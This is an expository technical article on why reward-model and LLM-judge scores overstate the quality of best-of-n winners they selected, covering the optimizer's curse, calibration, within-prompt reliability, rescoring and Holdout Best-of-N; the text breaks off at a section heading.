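# Score inflation when best-of-n outputs are evaluated by the reward model that selected them

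## Best-of-n sampling, reward models and the optimizer's curse

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without further training. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The second model is usually a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers human judges will prefer. The procedure is also called rejection sampling or reranking.

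The selecting reward model's average score for the returned answers generally overstates their true quality, although it is easy to compute because the scores already exist. True quality usually means the average judgement of the intended human raters, or verified correctness. Same-scorer inflation is the average of the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus that answer's true quality, with both on a common scale.

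### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, and reward models typically learn from such comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give a well-documented case. Their labellers read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and picked the better summary; the published dataset holds 64,832 of these choices. The researchers then took a language model that could already write summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for post x and summary y. Training adjusts the network to minimise, on average over the comparisons,

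loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, rejected summary) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred summary has a much higher score and large when the order is wrong. Behind it stands the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 0 means 50%, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

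The resulting scores are useful but imperfect. On summaries from a model of its own size, the larger of the two main reward models agreed with individual labellers 69.7% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with each other (70.8%). Some of its mistakes were systematic. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model gave the improved version the higher score only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. An ordinary reward model gives the same text the same score on every run, so scoring the answer again reproduces such a mistake.

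### Drawing n answers and keeping one

When n = 4, for example, the language model independently writes four answers to a prompt, with enough randomness in its word choice that they differ. The selecting reward model scores them −0.3, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.8. The procedure returns the answer that scored 1.8 and discards the rest.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used best-of-n sampling with 4, 16 or 64 candidates from a model that searches the web before answering a question. Human judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its answers sampled without selection 68% of the time. This gain required generating 64 times as many answers but no extra training.

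The choice of winner depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order, such as doubling every score, leaves the winner the same. For the same reason, a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-n, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves. A report of quality, however, depends on the value of the score, which has no natural unit.

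### Putting score and quality in the same units

The training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change the loss. Liu and colleagues note that comparison data can identify only reward differences. Since judges compare answers to the same prompt, even a separate constant for each prompt would be undetectable in the data. The scale of the scores is also a convention. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) divide the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a noise scale β, and doubling both β and every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

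Researchers therefore choose the zero and the scale themselves. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted theirs so that the model's answers averaged zero before any selection or training against the reward. They also rescaled the scores because their training labels had left the predicted probabilities miscalibrated.

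It therefore makes no sense to say that a score of 1.8 overstates quality until both are in the same units. The usual choice is the win rate over a baseline answer, such as a human-written reference or a single unselected answer from the same model. If the baseline scores 0.4, the winner above, at 1.8, leads it by 1.4. Since σ(1.4) is about 0.80, the reward model predicts that judges will prefer the winner 80% of the time. If human judges in fact prefer it 65% of the time, the overstatement is 15 percentage points. We can also express the overstatement on the reward model's own scale. A 65% win rate corresponds to a lead of ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, so the lead of 1.4 was 0.78 too large. Adding 10 points to every score would change neither result.

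Inflation is an average, so an evaluator has to make this comparison over many prompts and average the predicted probabilities. Applying σ to the average lead gives a different answer because σ is nonlinear. The evaluator also should not choose the baseline by its score, because that would inflate the baseline's score too and hide part of the winner's inflation.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysis explains why we should expect an overstatement. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider a decision maker who estimates the value of n alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are noisy but unbiased, meaning that the error on each alternative averages zero whatever the true values are. But the estimate for the chosen alternative is too high on average, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed.

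Their first example has three alternatives, each with a true value of zero. The three estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest estimate is below zero only when all three are, which happens one time in eight, and on average it is 0.85. Since the chosen alternative is worth zero, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It rises to 1.03 with four alternatives and 1.54 with ten. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, so the bias comes entirely from choosing the highest.

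*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of the result that requires few assumptions. Let A be the alternative with the highest estimate and B the truly best alternative.

- The disappointment is A's estimate minus A's true value. B is worth at least as much as A, so the disappointment is at least A's estimate minus B's true value.
- A's estimate is at least as high as B's, so that quantity is in turn at least B's estimate minus B's true value.
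- B's estimate is unbiased, so this last difference averages zero, and the average disappointment cannot be negative.

Nothing here requires a normal distribution, or errors that are independent of each other.

Disappointment is close to its worst when the alternatives have equal true values. When their true values differ widely, the decision maker usually picks the best one, and its estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler illustrated this in their Figure 3 with three alternatives worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but the disappointment values they printed were wrong. In their correction to the article, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation and gave new values, some of which follow.

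| Separation Δ | Disappointment as printed | Corrected | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The value of 0.85 and the direction of the effect are still correct, but the optimizer's curse shrinks much more slowly than the original figure suggested. The uncorrected numbers still circulate, and Ben-Haim's 2019 notes reproduce them.

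The idea behind the optimizer's curse predates the term. Smith and Winkler took "postdecision surprise", the difference between a choice's actual and estimated value, from Harrison and March (1984). *The Optimizer's Curse* also cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on bias in the revenue estimates of capital projects and a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding.

### From alternatives to answers

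The optimizer's curse argument applies to best-of-n almost unchanged. The n candidate answers are the alternatives, their reward scores are the estimates, and the reported score is the highest of the n. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same argument to systems that repeatedly adopt whichever candidate has the best measured performance.

Smith and Winkler's estimates are random, whereas a reward model's error on a given answer is fixed. The randomness in best-of-n comes from the draw of candidates. For example, the bias towards long summaries means that, among summaries of equal quality, long ones score too high and short ones too low. These errors may cancel over all the summaries the language model could write, but the top score in any batch will still tend to belong to a long one.

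Selecting the highest-scoring candidate adds no bias when every candidate's score has the same error. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good alternatives, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The higher estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time, with no bias on average, if the errors are always equal. Similarly, if a reward model overrates every possible answer to a prompt by the same amount, selection doesn't inflate the score further, and the excess cancels when the score is compared with that of a baseline answer to the same prompt.

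The assumption that estimates are unbiased matters more. It requires that the scores of answers of any given quality average to that quality when both are in the same units. Shrinking the scores towards the average by the right amount breaks this condition and avoids the curse, which is the principle behind Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy.

### What the curse does not imply

The optimizer's curse makes the reported score too high, but it doesn't follow that the chosen answer is no better than one picked at random, or that answers get worse as n grows.

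Candidate answers from a language model differ in quality, so selecting by a score that tracks quality even loosely will tend to yield better ones. Selection gains nothing in the example with three alternatives because all three are worthless. The 68% preference for WebGPT's best-of-64 answers came from human judges, so the inflation in the reward model's scores does not affect that figure.

In a simple model from Gao and colleagues, a candidate's score equals its true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If half of the variance in scores among candidates comes from true quality, a candidate that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point above average in quality. Its score is therefore inflated by an average of 1 point, but selecting it is still a real improvement over choosing at random.

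Experimenters who test several treatments and adopt the winner face the same confusion. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the overstatement in the winner's estimate from regret, the loss from not adopting the truly best treatment. Regret depends only on which treatment the experimenter picked, not on its estimate. Likewise, correcting the winner's score after best-of-n selection makes the report more accurate but doesn't change the quality of the answer.

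The claim that quality falls as n grows needs more than noise. In the simple model above, expected quality rises with the score, so a larger n keeps helping, by less than the scores suggest. But Gao and colleagues did observe a fall. They let a large reward model stand in for human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, selected answers with the small models and scored the winners with the large one. The winners' quality followed

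R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model and d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would ordinarily write. Quality on this curve peaks at d = α/2β and declines beyond it. The researchers fitted the form on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. They concluded that either the noise was not of the simple kind or something else was at work, and put most of the decline down to the latter: strong selection turns up answers unlike those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are a poorer guide. Their illustration is a model that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and goes on rewarding length past the point where it helps.

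Whether accuracy declines as n grows depends on the extremes of the scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the highest scores of correct and incorrect answers to questions with checkable answers. If scores follow normal distributions and those of incorrect answers vary much more widely, the highest scores come increasingly from incorrect answers, and a large n reduces accuracy. Under other conditions, accuracy improves steadily with n.

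Quality may also level off. Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that a fixed number of human comparisons limits the improvement that any amount of optimisation can deliver. If quality stays at such a limit while the top score keeps rising, inflation grows even though quality does not fall.

Score inflation and a decline in true quality need separate measurements. To check for a decline, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) plots the ground-truth score of the reward model's pick against the number of candidates, up to 32. The reward model's own score can't show a decline, because adding a candidate never lowers the highest score.

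## How large the overstatement is, and when it vanishes

The size of the inflation depends on the number of candidates and on how much of the variation in their scores is error. If the errors are normal and independent of quality, a short formula gives its exact size. Real reward models depart from these assumptions, usually in ways that make the formula inaccurate.

### The normal case

We model a candidate's score as r = q + e, where q is its true quality relative to the average of the language model's answers to the same prompt, and e is the selecting model's error. We assume that q and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances s² and σ², respectively. We write κ_n for the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

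- The score is the sum of two independent normal quantities, so it is normal too, with variance s² + σ². The highest of n scores therefore averages κ_n√(s² + σ²).
- Answers that score r have an average quality of r × s²/(s² + σ²). Gao and colleagues prove this, and show that it also holds approximately when the errors are not normal but all lie within a narrow range. The fraction s²/(s² + σ²) is the reliability of the scores, the share of their variation among candidates for one prompt that reflects true quality.
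- Once we know the winner's own score, the losing scores add no information about its quality. Its average quality is therefore the reliability times its average score, which comes to κ_n s²/√(s² + σ²).

Subtracting quality from score leaves an inflation of κ_n σ²/√(s² + σ²).

With s = σ = 1, half of the variance in scores is error. At n = 16, κ_n is about 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.50. The winner's true quality averages 1.25, so the score overstates it by 1.25 on average.

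| n | κ_n | Winning score | True quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

Answer quality and score inflation both increase with the number of candidates. Going from 16 candidates to 64 improves the selected answer by 0.41 on average and increases the overstatement by the same amount.

Both grow slowly because κ_n does. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the bound κ_n ≤ √(2 log n), with a gap that shrinks to zero as n grows, though very slowly. At n = 16 the bound is 2.35 and the true value is 1.77, and at n = 1,000 they are 3.72 and 3.24. Using the bound in place of κ_n would exaggerate the inflation at any practical n.

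The inflation is zero when n = 1, since κ_1 = 0, and when σ = 0. For a given σ, it is largest when s = 0, because then all candidates are equally good and the whole winning score is error. With n = 16 and s = 1, the inflation varies with σ as follows:

| σ | Reliability | Winning score | True quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
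| 2 | 0.20 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

The noisiest of the three reward models gives the highest winning score but selects the worst answers. Ranking the models by the scores they give their own winners would reverse their order by actual answer quality.

Inflation falls as s grows, but more slowly than in Smith and Winkler's example with three fixed alternatives. Their corrected figure for the expected disappointment is 0.13 when the true values are −2.4, 0 and 2.4. The expected disappointment is 0.33 for three candidates whose quality varies at random with a standard deviation of 2.4. It is larger because random draws sometimes put the two best candidates close enough together for noise to decide between them.

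The share of the winning score that reflects real quality equals the reliability, whatever n is. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) also derives this result. If the reliability is 0.5, a winning score of 2.5 implies an average quality of 1.25, whether it came from 4 candidates or 64. A larger n only makes high winning scores more common.

Developers seldom publish reliability, but they often publish pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. Wen and colleagues connect the two through an integral that they solve numerically. It also has a closed form:

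accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability)/π.

A pairwise accuracy of 70% corresponds to a reliability of about 0.35, 75% to 0.50, and 90% to 0.90. So even if a reward model ordered nine pairs in ten correctly, about 10% of the winning score would be inflation. This conversion assumes that each pair is two ordinary answers from the same language model to the same prompt, but most benchmarks choose their pairs differently.

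### What a baseline removes

If the reward model makes the same error on every answer to a prompt, subtracting the score of any baseline answer to that prompt removes the error. But an error that favours one language model's usual style cancels only if the baseline comes from the same model. For example, if the reward model adds 0.5 to every answer in that style, the reported lead over a human-written baseline is 0.5 too large even at n = 1.

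Comparing the winner with an unselected baseline does not remove the inflation from selection, because the reward model's error averages zero for the baseline but is positive on average for the winner. With s = σ = 1 and n = 16, the reported lead over the baseline is 2.50, but the true lead is 1.25.

If the same reward model also selected the baseline, the baseline's score is inflated too, so part of the overstatement cancels. Best-of-64 appears to improve on best-of-16 by 0.82, but the real improvement is 0.41. The overstatement is therefore 0.41, compared with 1.66 when the baseline is an unselected answer.

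The same applies when comparing two language models, each by its best of 16 answers. The inflation cancels completely if s and σ are the same for both models. If only σ differs, the comparison favours the model whose answers the reward model scores more erratically.

An error of scale does not cancel at all. A reward model whose scores are twice too large doubles every lead.

### The exception: calibrated scores

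Inflation vanishes for every n if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of r have an average quality of r. The winner's expected quality then equals its score, whatever that score is. The distributions need not be normal, but the candidates must be independent draws from the distribution on which the scores are calibrated, and the selection must use only the scores.

In the example with s = σ = 1, halving every score calibrates the scores without changing which answer wins. The highest of 16 halved scores averages 1.25, which equals the winner's average quality.

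This is consistent with the optimizer's curse, which applies to unbiased estimates, because calibrated scores need not be unbiased in the same sense. An unbiased score means that answers of quality q have an average score of q, whereas calibration requires that answers with score r have an average quality of r. Before the halving, answers of quality 2 score 2 on average, but answers that score 2 have an average quality of only 1. Halving the scores calibrates them, so that answers that score 1 have an average quality of 1, but answers of quality 2 then score only 1 on average.

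Only an error-free score can meet both conditions, because together they require scores and quality to vary equally. The curse's condition implies that scores vary at least as much as quality, and calibration implies that quality varies at least as much as scores.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is meant to calibrate scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the optimizer's curse as one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise it. It says this form seems the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!"), but adds that the Bayesian calculation is often infeasible.

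### Why real reward models miss the exception

Calibration removes the inflation only if the reliability estimate is accurate. If the true reliability is 0.5 and a developer estimates 0.6, multiplying the scores by 0.6 leaves an inflation of 0.25 at n = 16 and 0.33 at n = 64. An estimate of 0.4 would understate quality by the same amounts. Calibration data are also scarce for the high-scoring answers that best-of-n selects. The best of 64 candidates typically comes from about the top 1.5% of answers, and a calibration set of 500 ordinary answers contains only about eight of those.

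Calibration also holds only for a particular pairing of reward model and language model. Suppose halving the scores was correct, but the developer then trains the language model further, so that its answers vary less and s drops from 1 to 0.5. The reliability falls to 0.2. With 16 candidates, the halved winning score averages 0.99 and the true quality 0.39, so the score is again inflated, by 0.59, even though the reward model has not changed.

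Experiments by Gao and colleagues show that calibration on ordinary answers may not carry over to the winners that best-of-n selects. The researchers rescaled the scores using a fit on a validation set. This is roughly the shrinkage that calibration requires, but the winners' scores still exceeded their true quality. The gap was almost the same for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

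### Heavy tails and errors that depend on quality

The formula takes κ_n from the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Heavy-tailed errors produce extreme values much more often and can lead to a very different result. If the chance of an error above t falls only as 1/t³, multiplying n by 64 makes the largest error about four times as large. For normal errors, increasing n by the same factor, from 16 to 1,024, raises κ_n only from 1.77 to 3.25.

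If quality is normally distributed and errors are heavy-tailed, the winner at a very large n is usually the candidate with the largest error. Its average quality falls back towards that of an unselected answer, and nearly all of its score is inflation. But if no error exceeds some value δ, the inflation cannot exceed δ, however many candidates there are.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) tested reward models for heavy tails and found light tails. It also proves that strong selection does not lower quality when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. It therefore attributes the drop in quality that Gao and colleagues observed to errors that depend on quality.

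Such errors can do harm even if they average zero at every level of quality. In an example from the same paper, quality has a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a quality between −1 and 1 receive errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers receive none. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors. Answers that score 2 have an average quality of 0.87, while those that score 4 average 0.29. As the score increases without limit, average quality approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the better answers in the noisy range need smaller errors to reach a given score. The paper is still correct that quality stays bounded while the winning score keeps rising.

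*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an even simpler case. A language model produces three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, and it looks informative on ordinary output. But it scores the rare answer C highest, although C is the worst. In this example, best-of-n raises average quality from 0.74 for a single answer to 0.84 at n = 4. Quality then drops to 0.76 at n = 16 and 0.54 at n = 64, because larger batches are more likely to contain C. The average winning score still rises slightly, from 0.61 at n = 4 to 0.63 at n = 64.

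The normal model also helps interpret the curve R = d(α − βd) that Gao and colleagues fitted to the winners' true quality. For n between 4 and 1,000, κ_n stays close to 1.3 times their distance d, so the model predicts that score and quality both rise nearly linearly with d. Gao and colleagues interpret the α term as this linear rise in quality, and attribute the amount by which the reward score's slope exceeds α to independent noise. Independent normal noise cannot produce the −βd² term. Their data match the linear prediction only loosely, since a straight line did not fit the best-of-n reward scores well.

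Wen and colleagues also found pairs of reward models that fell well off the curve the normal model predicts. They trained ten reward models, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the truth while the others selected answers from as many as 1,280 candidates. When the model trained on unflipped labels served as the truth, quality hardly fell under strong selection. When the one trained with 15% of its labels flipped served as the truth, quality declined under nearly all the others, even at similar accuracy. A reward model's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how far its scores will overstate the quality of the answers it selects.

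### Why reliability must be measured within prompts

Scores can also be calibrated over a whole collection of prompts and still be very inaccurate within each one. Almost every answer to an easy prompt is good, while the language model fails on some other prompts every time. A reward model that recognises easy prompts will agree well with true quality overall. This does not help best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

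Suppose that s = σ = 1 within each prompt, as before, and that average quality varies across prompts with a variance of 8. Across all prompts, the scores then have a variance of 10, of which 9 is quality. The pooled reliability is 0.9, so multiplying every score by 0.9 calibrates the collection as a whole, but the right factor within a prompt is still 0.5. At n = 16, the winners' scaled scores average 2.25 and their quality averages 1.25, so the scaling reduces inflation from 1.25 to 1.00.

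Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much the two kinds of agreement can differ, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four candidate answers. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the dataset's reference scores served as true quality. GPT-5 is a language-model judge rather than a trained reward model, but the arithmetic of selection is the same.

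The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Reliability is the square of the correlation with true quality, so the pooled correlation gives a reliability of 22%, but the within-prompt reliability, which is what matters for selection, is only about 7%.

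Selecting the answer the judge ranked highest achieved only 21.0% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. The top-ranked answer was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, not much more than the 25% expected from guessing.

In the normal model, this share of the possible gain equals the within-prompt correlation. Perfect selection would reach a quality of κ_n s, and selection by the score reaches κ_n s²/√(s² + σ²), so the ratio is s/√(s² + σ²), the square root of the reliability. The model therefore predicts 27% here. Landesberg attributes the shortfall partly to ties, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs.

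He also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts. The last column below squares the within-prompt correlation.

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain | Implied reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% | 0.22 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% | 0.07 |
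| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% | 0.05 |

For every judge, the share of the possible gain it captured is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, so the normal formula does fairly well here despite its assumptions. The within-prompt correlation wrongly ranks GPT-4.1-mini above Claude Sonnet 4, which captured slightly more of the gain. The overall correlation ranks the five judges correctly, but it is 11 to 23 percentage points higher than the share each captured.

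The correlation measures how well a judge chooses. The slope of true quality on score within prompts, which is the average rise in quality for each extra point of score, measures the size of the inflation more directly. Landesberg's figures for GPT-5 imply a slope of about 0.40 when both scales run from 0 to 1. If a point means the same on both scales, about 60% of a winner's lead in score over the average candidate would be inflation. A reliability of 7% would imply 93% inflation under r = q + e, but that model doesn't fit this judge, which compresses real differences in quality as well as adding noise.

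To estimate the slope, the evaluator needs quality ratings for several unselected answers to each prompt. The evaluator subtracts each prompt's average score from its scores and its average rating from its ratings, then regresses the rating differences on the score differences. Random noise in the ratings lowers the correlation but leaves the estimated slope correct on average.

The answers in such a test have to resemble the candidates in actual use. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to the comparisons, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain that the judge captured rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling good answers apart. His main test probably has some of this problem too, because its four candidates came from two sizes of Llama model and two system prompts, whereas best-of-n normally draws every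 candidate from one model with one system prompt. In a pilot that did so, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and the judge captured only 2.2% of the possible gain, but the pilot had just 24 prompts.

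## Scoring the winner again with the same judge

The simplest remedy is to discard the winning score and have the same judge score the winner again. The first score is too high on average because it was used to select the winner. The second score avoids this bias if its error is independent of the first score's error. How much inflation rescoring removes therefore depends on how much of the judge's error changes between calls.

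### Call noise and fixed error

Suppose a judge's scores for an answer worth 6 points would average 8 over many calls, and three of those calls give 8, 7 and 9. The judge's fixed error on this answer is 2 points, and scoring the answer again doesn't remove it. The differences of 0, −1 and +1 from the average are call noise, the part of the error that varies from call to call.

An ordinary reward model has only fixed error, so scoring the winner again returns the same inflated score. Some newer reward models vary between calls. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one that draws each score at random from a learned distribution, and *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes generative reward models, which write out an assessment and can produce a different one each time. A prompted language-model judge also writes its verdict word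 by word, so it has both call noise and fixed error when its temperature (the setting for how randomly it chooses words) is above zero.

We can use the normal model from the previous section to find the effect of a fresh score. We split the error variance σ² into a fixed part, σ_f², and noise that varies between calls, σ_c², and assume the judge scores each candidate once.

- A fresh score has new call noise, which averages zero, but the same fixed error. On average it therefore equals the winner's quality plus its fixed error, which comes to κ_n(s² + σ_f²)/√(s² + σ²).
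- Subtracting the winner's true quality leaves an inflation of κ_n σ_f²/√(s² + σ²).

The fresh score thus removes a fraction σ_c²/σ² of the inflation, the share of the error variance that is call noise. The table shows this reduction for the earlier example with s = σ = 1 and n = 16, where the winner's true quality averages 1.25.

| Call noise as a share of error variance | Fresh score | Remaining inflation |
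|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 35% | 2.06 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 1.62 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 1.25 | 0.00 |

Extra calls can also improve the selection if the judge scores every candidate several times and the candidate with the highest average wins. In the 35% case, averaging a very large number of calls would raise the winner's quality from 1.25 to 1.37. But it would also raise the inflation that remains in a fresh score from 0.81 to 0.89, because removing call noise makes the selection depend more on fixed error.

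### How much of a judge's error is call noise

Sunkavalli (2026) measured both parts in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Twelve language-model judges each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and at a temperature of 0.7. The variance between repeated calls (call noise) was 1,877. The variance of each judge's stable disagreements with the panel about particular essays was 3,471. Call noise was 35% of the sum, which is the figure in the table above. Averaging three calls reduces the sum from 5,348 to 4,097, and no number of calls can bring it below 3,471.

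Call noise probably makes up a smaller share of the error than Sunkavalli calculated. His calculation compares each judge with the other eleven, so it treats a mistake that all twelve make about an essay as a feature of the essay, not as fixed error. Even with three calls averaged, the judges' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56. He concludes that replication makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias.

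Other studies disagree about how noisy repeated calls are. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical settings. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which the judge picks the better of two chatbots, agreement between runs was between 0.27 and 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found agreement of 0.89 to 0.97 between repeated calls to newer commercial models at a temperature of 1, on a similar chance-corrected scale. The same models' agreement with human raters was only 0.56 to 0.75, so most of their error must have been the same from call to call.

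Even noisy judges seem to have a lot of fixed error. Haldar and Hockenmaier also had their judges decide whether summaries were consistent with the source article. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised Qwen 3's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6% and Llama 3.1's from 59.1% to 61.4%, so most of the mistakes remained.

### Lowering the temperature

Setting the temperature to zero can reduce call noise, but some of that noise turns into fixed error instead of disappearing. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

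Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, gave a Qwen model 40 comparisons in 48 wordings, with the two candidates in both orders and four calls for each combination. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 35% to 0.6%, but raised their measure of how much the verdicts depended on the wording from 0.011 to 0.054. A simple model explains the rise. If the judge leans slightly towards answer A under one wording and slightly towards B under another, it gives mixed verdicts under both at a high temperature. At temperature 0 it always follows the lean, so the wording alone decides the verdict.

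An evaluator who repeats the call at temperature 0 with the same wording will therefore usually get the same mistake. Randomly drawing a new wording and order for each call makes the error that depends on them vary again, so a fresh score can correct for it. This matters more for some judges than for others. Randomness between identical calls accounted for 76% of the disagreement among the verdicts of one Qwen model and 88% for GPT-OSS, but the order of the candidates was the largest source for Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are shares of a judge's disagreement with itself, so they exclude any error that persists through every rewording and reordering.

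### Holdout Best-of-N

Often the judge has already scored every candidate several times, and the evaluator wants to reuse those scores. The standard method in machine learning is to select on one part of the data and evaluate on the rest. In prompt optimisation, for example, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* reports that winners chosen on 16 test items kept 1% to 51% of their measured advantage on held-out items. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) applies the same principle to repeated scores of the same answers.

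Take three candidates with three scores each.

| Candidate | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6.33 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.00 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5.00 |

Ordinary evaluation would pick A for its average of 6.33 and report 6.33 as its quality. Holdout Best-of-N instead goes through three rotations.

- Select on scores 1 and 2. A has the highest average, 7.5. Its third score is 4.
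- Select on scores 2 and 3. B has the highest average, 6.5. Its first score is 5.
- Select on scores 3 and 1. A has the highest average, 6.5. Its second score is 6.

The estimate is the average of the three held-out scores, (4 + 5 + 6)/3 = 5.0. With K scores per candidate, the general formula is

estimate = (1/K) Σ_k R(W_k, k),

where R(i, k) is candidate i's k-th score and W_k is the candidate with the highest average over all the scores except the k-th. If candidates tie, the method averages their held-out scores. If the pool contains M answers, more than the n that best-of-n would draw, it averages over every possible set of n. This requires no enumeration. The answer ranked i-th from the bottom wins C(i−1, n−1) of the C(M, n) sets, where C counts combinations, so a single sort gives every answer's weight.

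The estimate is unbiased if the scores are independent and each candidate's scores all come from the same distribution. In each rotation, the selection scores determine the winner. The held-out score is independent of them, so its expected value is the judge's long-run average score for that winner. The selection scores have the same distribution as K − 1 new ones, so the winner is as good, on average, as one the judge would choose with K − 1 new calls. Each rotation therefore gives an unbiased estimate, and the average across rotations is also unbiased, even though the rotations share scores and are not independent.

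The guarantee covers the judge's long-run average score for the winner, not the winner's quality as humans would rate it, so the estimate still includes all of the judge's fixed error. The estimate also describes a slightly different selector. With three scores per candidate, 5.0 estimates the value of selecting with two calls, although the deployed system may use all three.

The two-call value is not necessarily a lower bound for the three-call value, because more calls do not always help. Shah and Li give a counterexample with two candidates whose long-run averages are 0 and 0.5, where each call adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The better candidate wins whenever the two have equal noise, which happens half the time with one call but only three times in eight with two. Its overall chance of winning falls from 75% to 69%, and the expected value of the winner falls from 0.375 to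 0.344.

The estimate also doesn't show how good the best candidate is. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that this kind of split underestimates the best candidate's value whenever the selector sometimes picks a worse one. This isn't a problem for best-of-n, because the user receives the selected answer.

### Why K scores cannot evaluate a K-score selector

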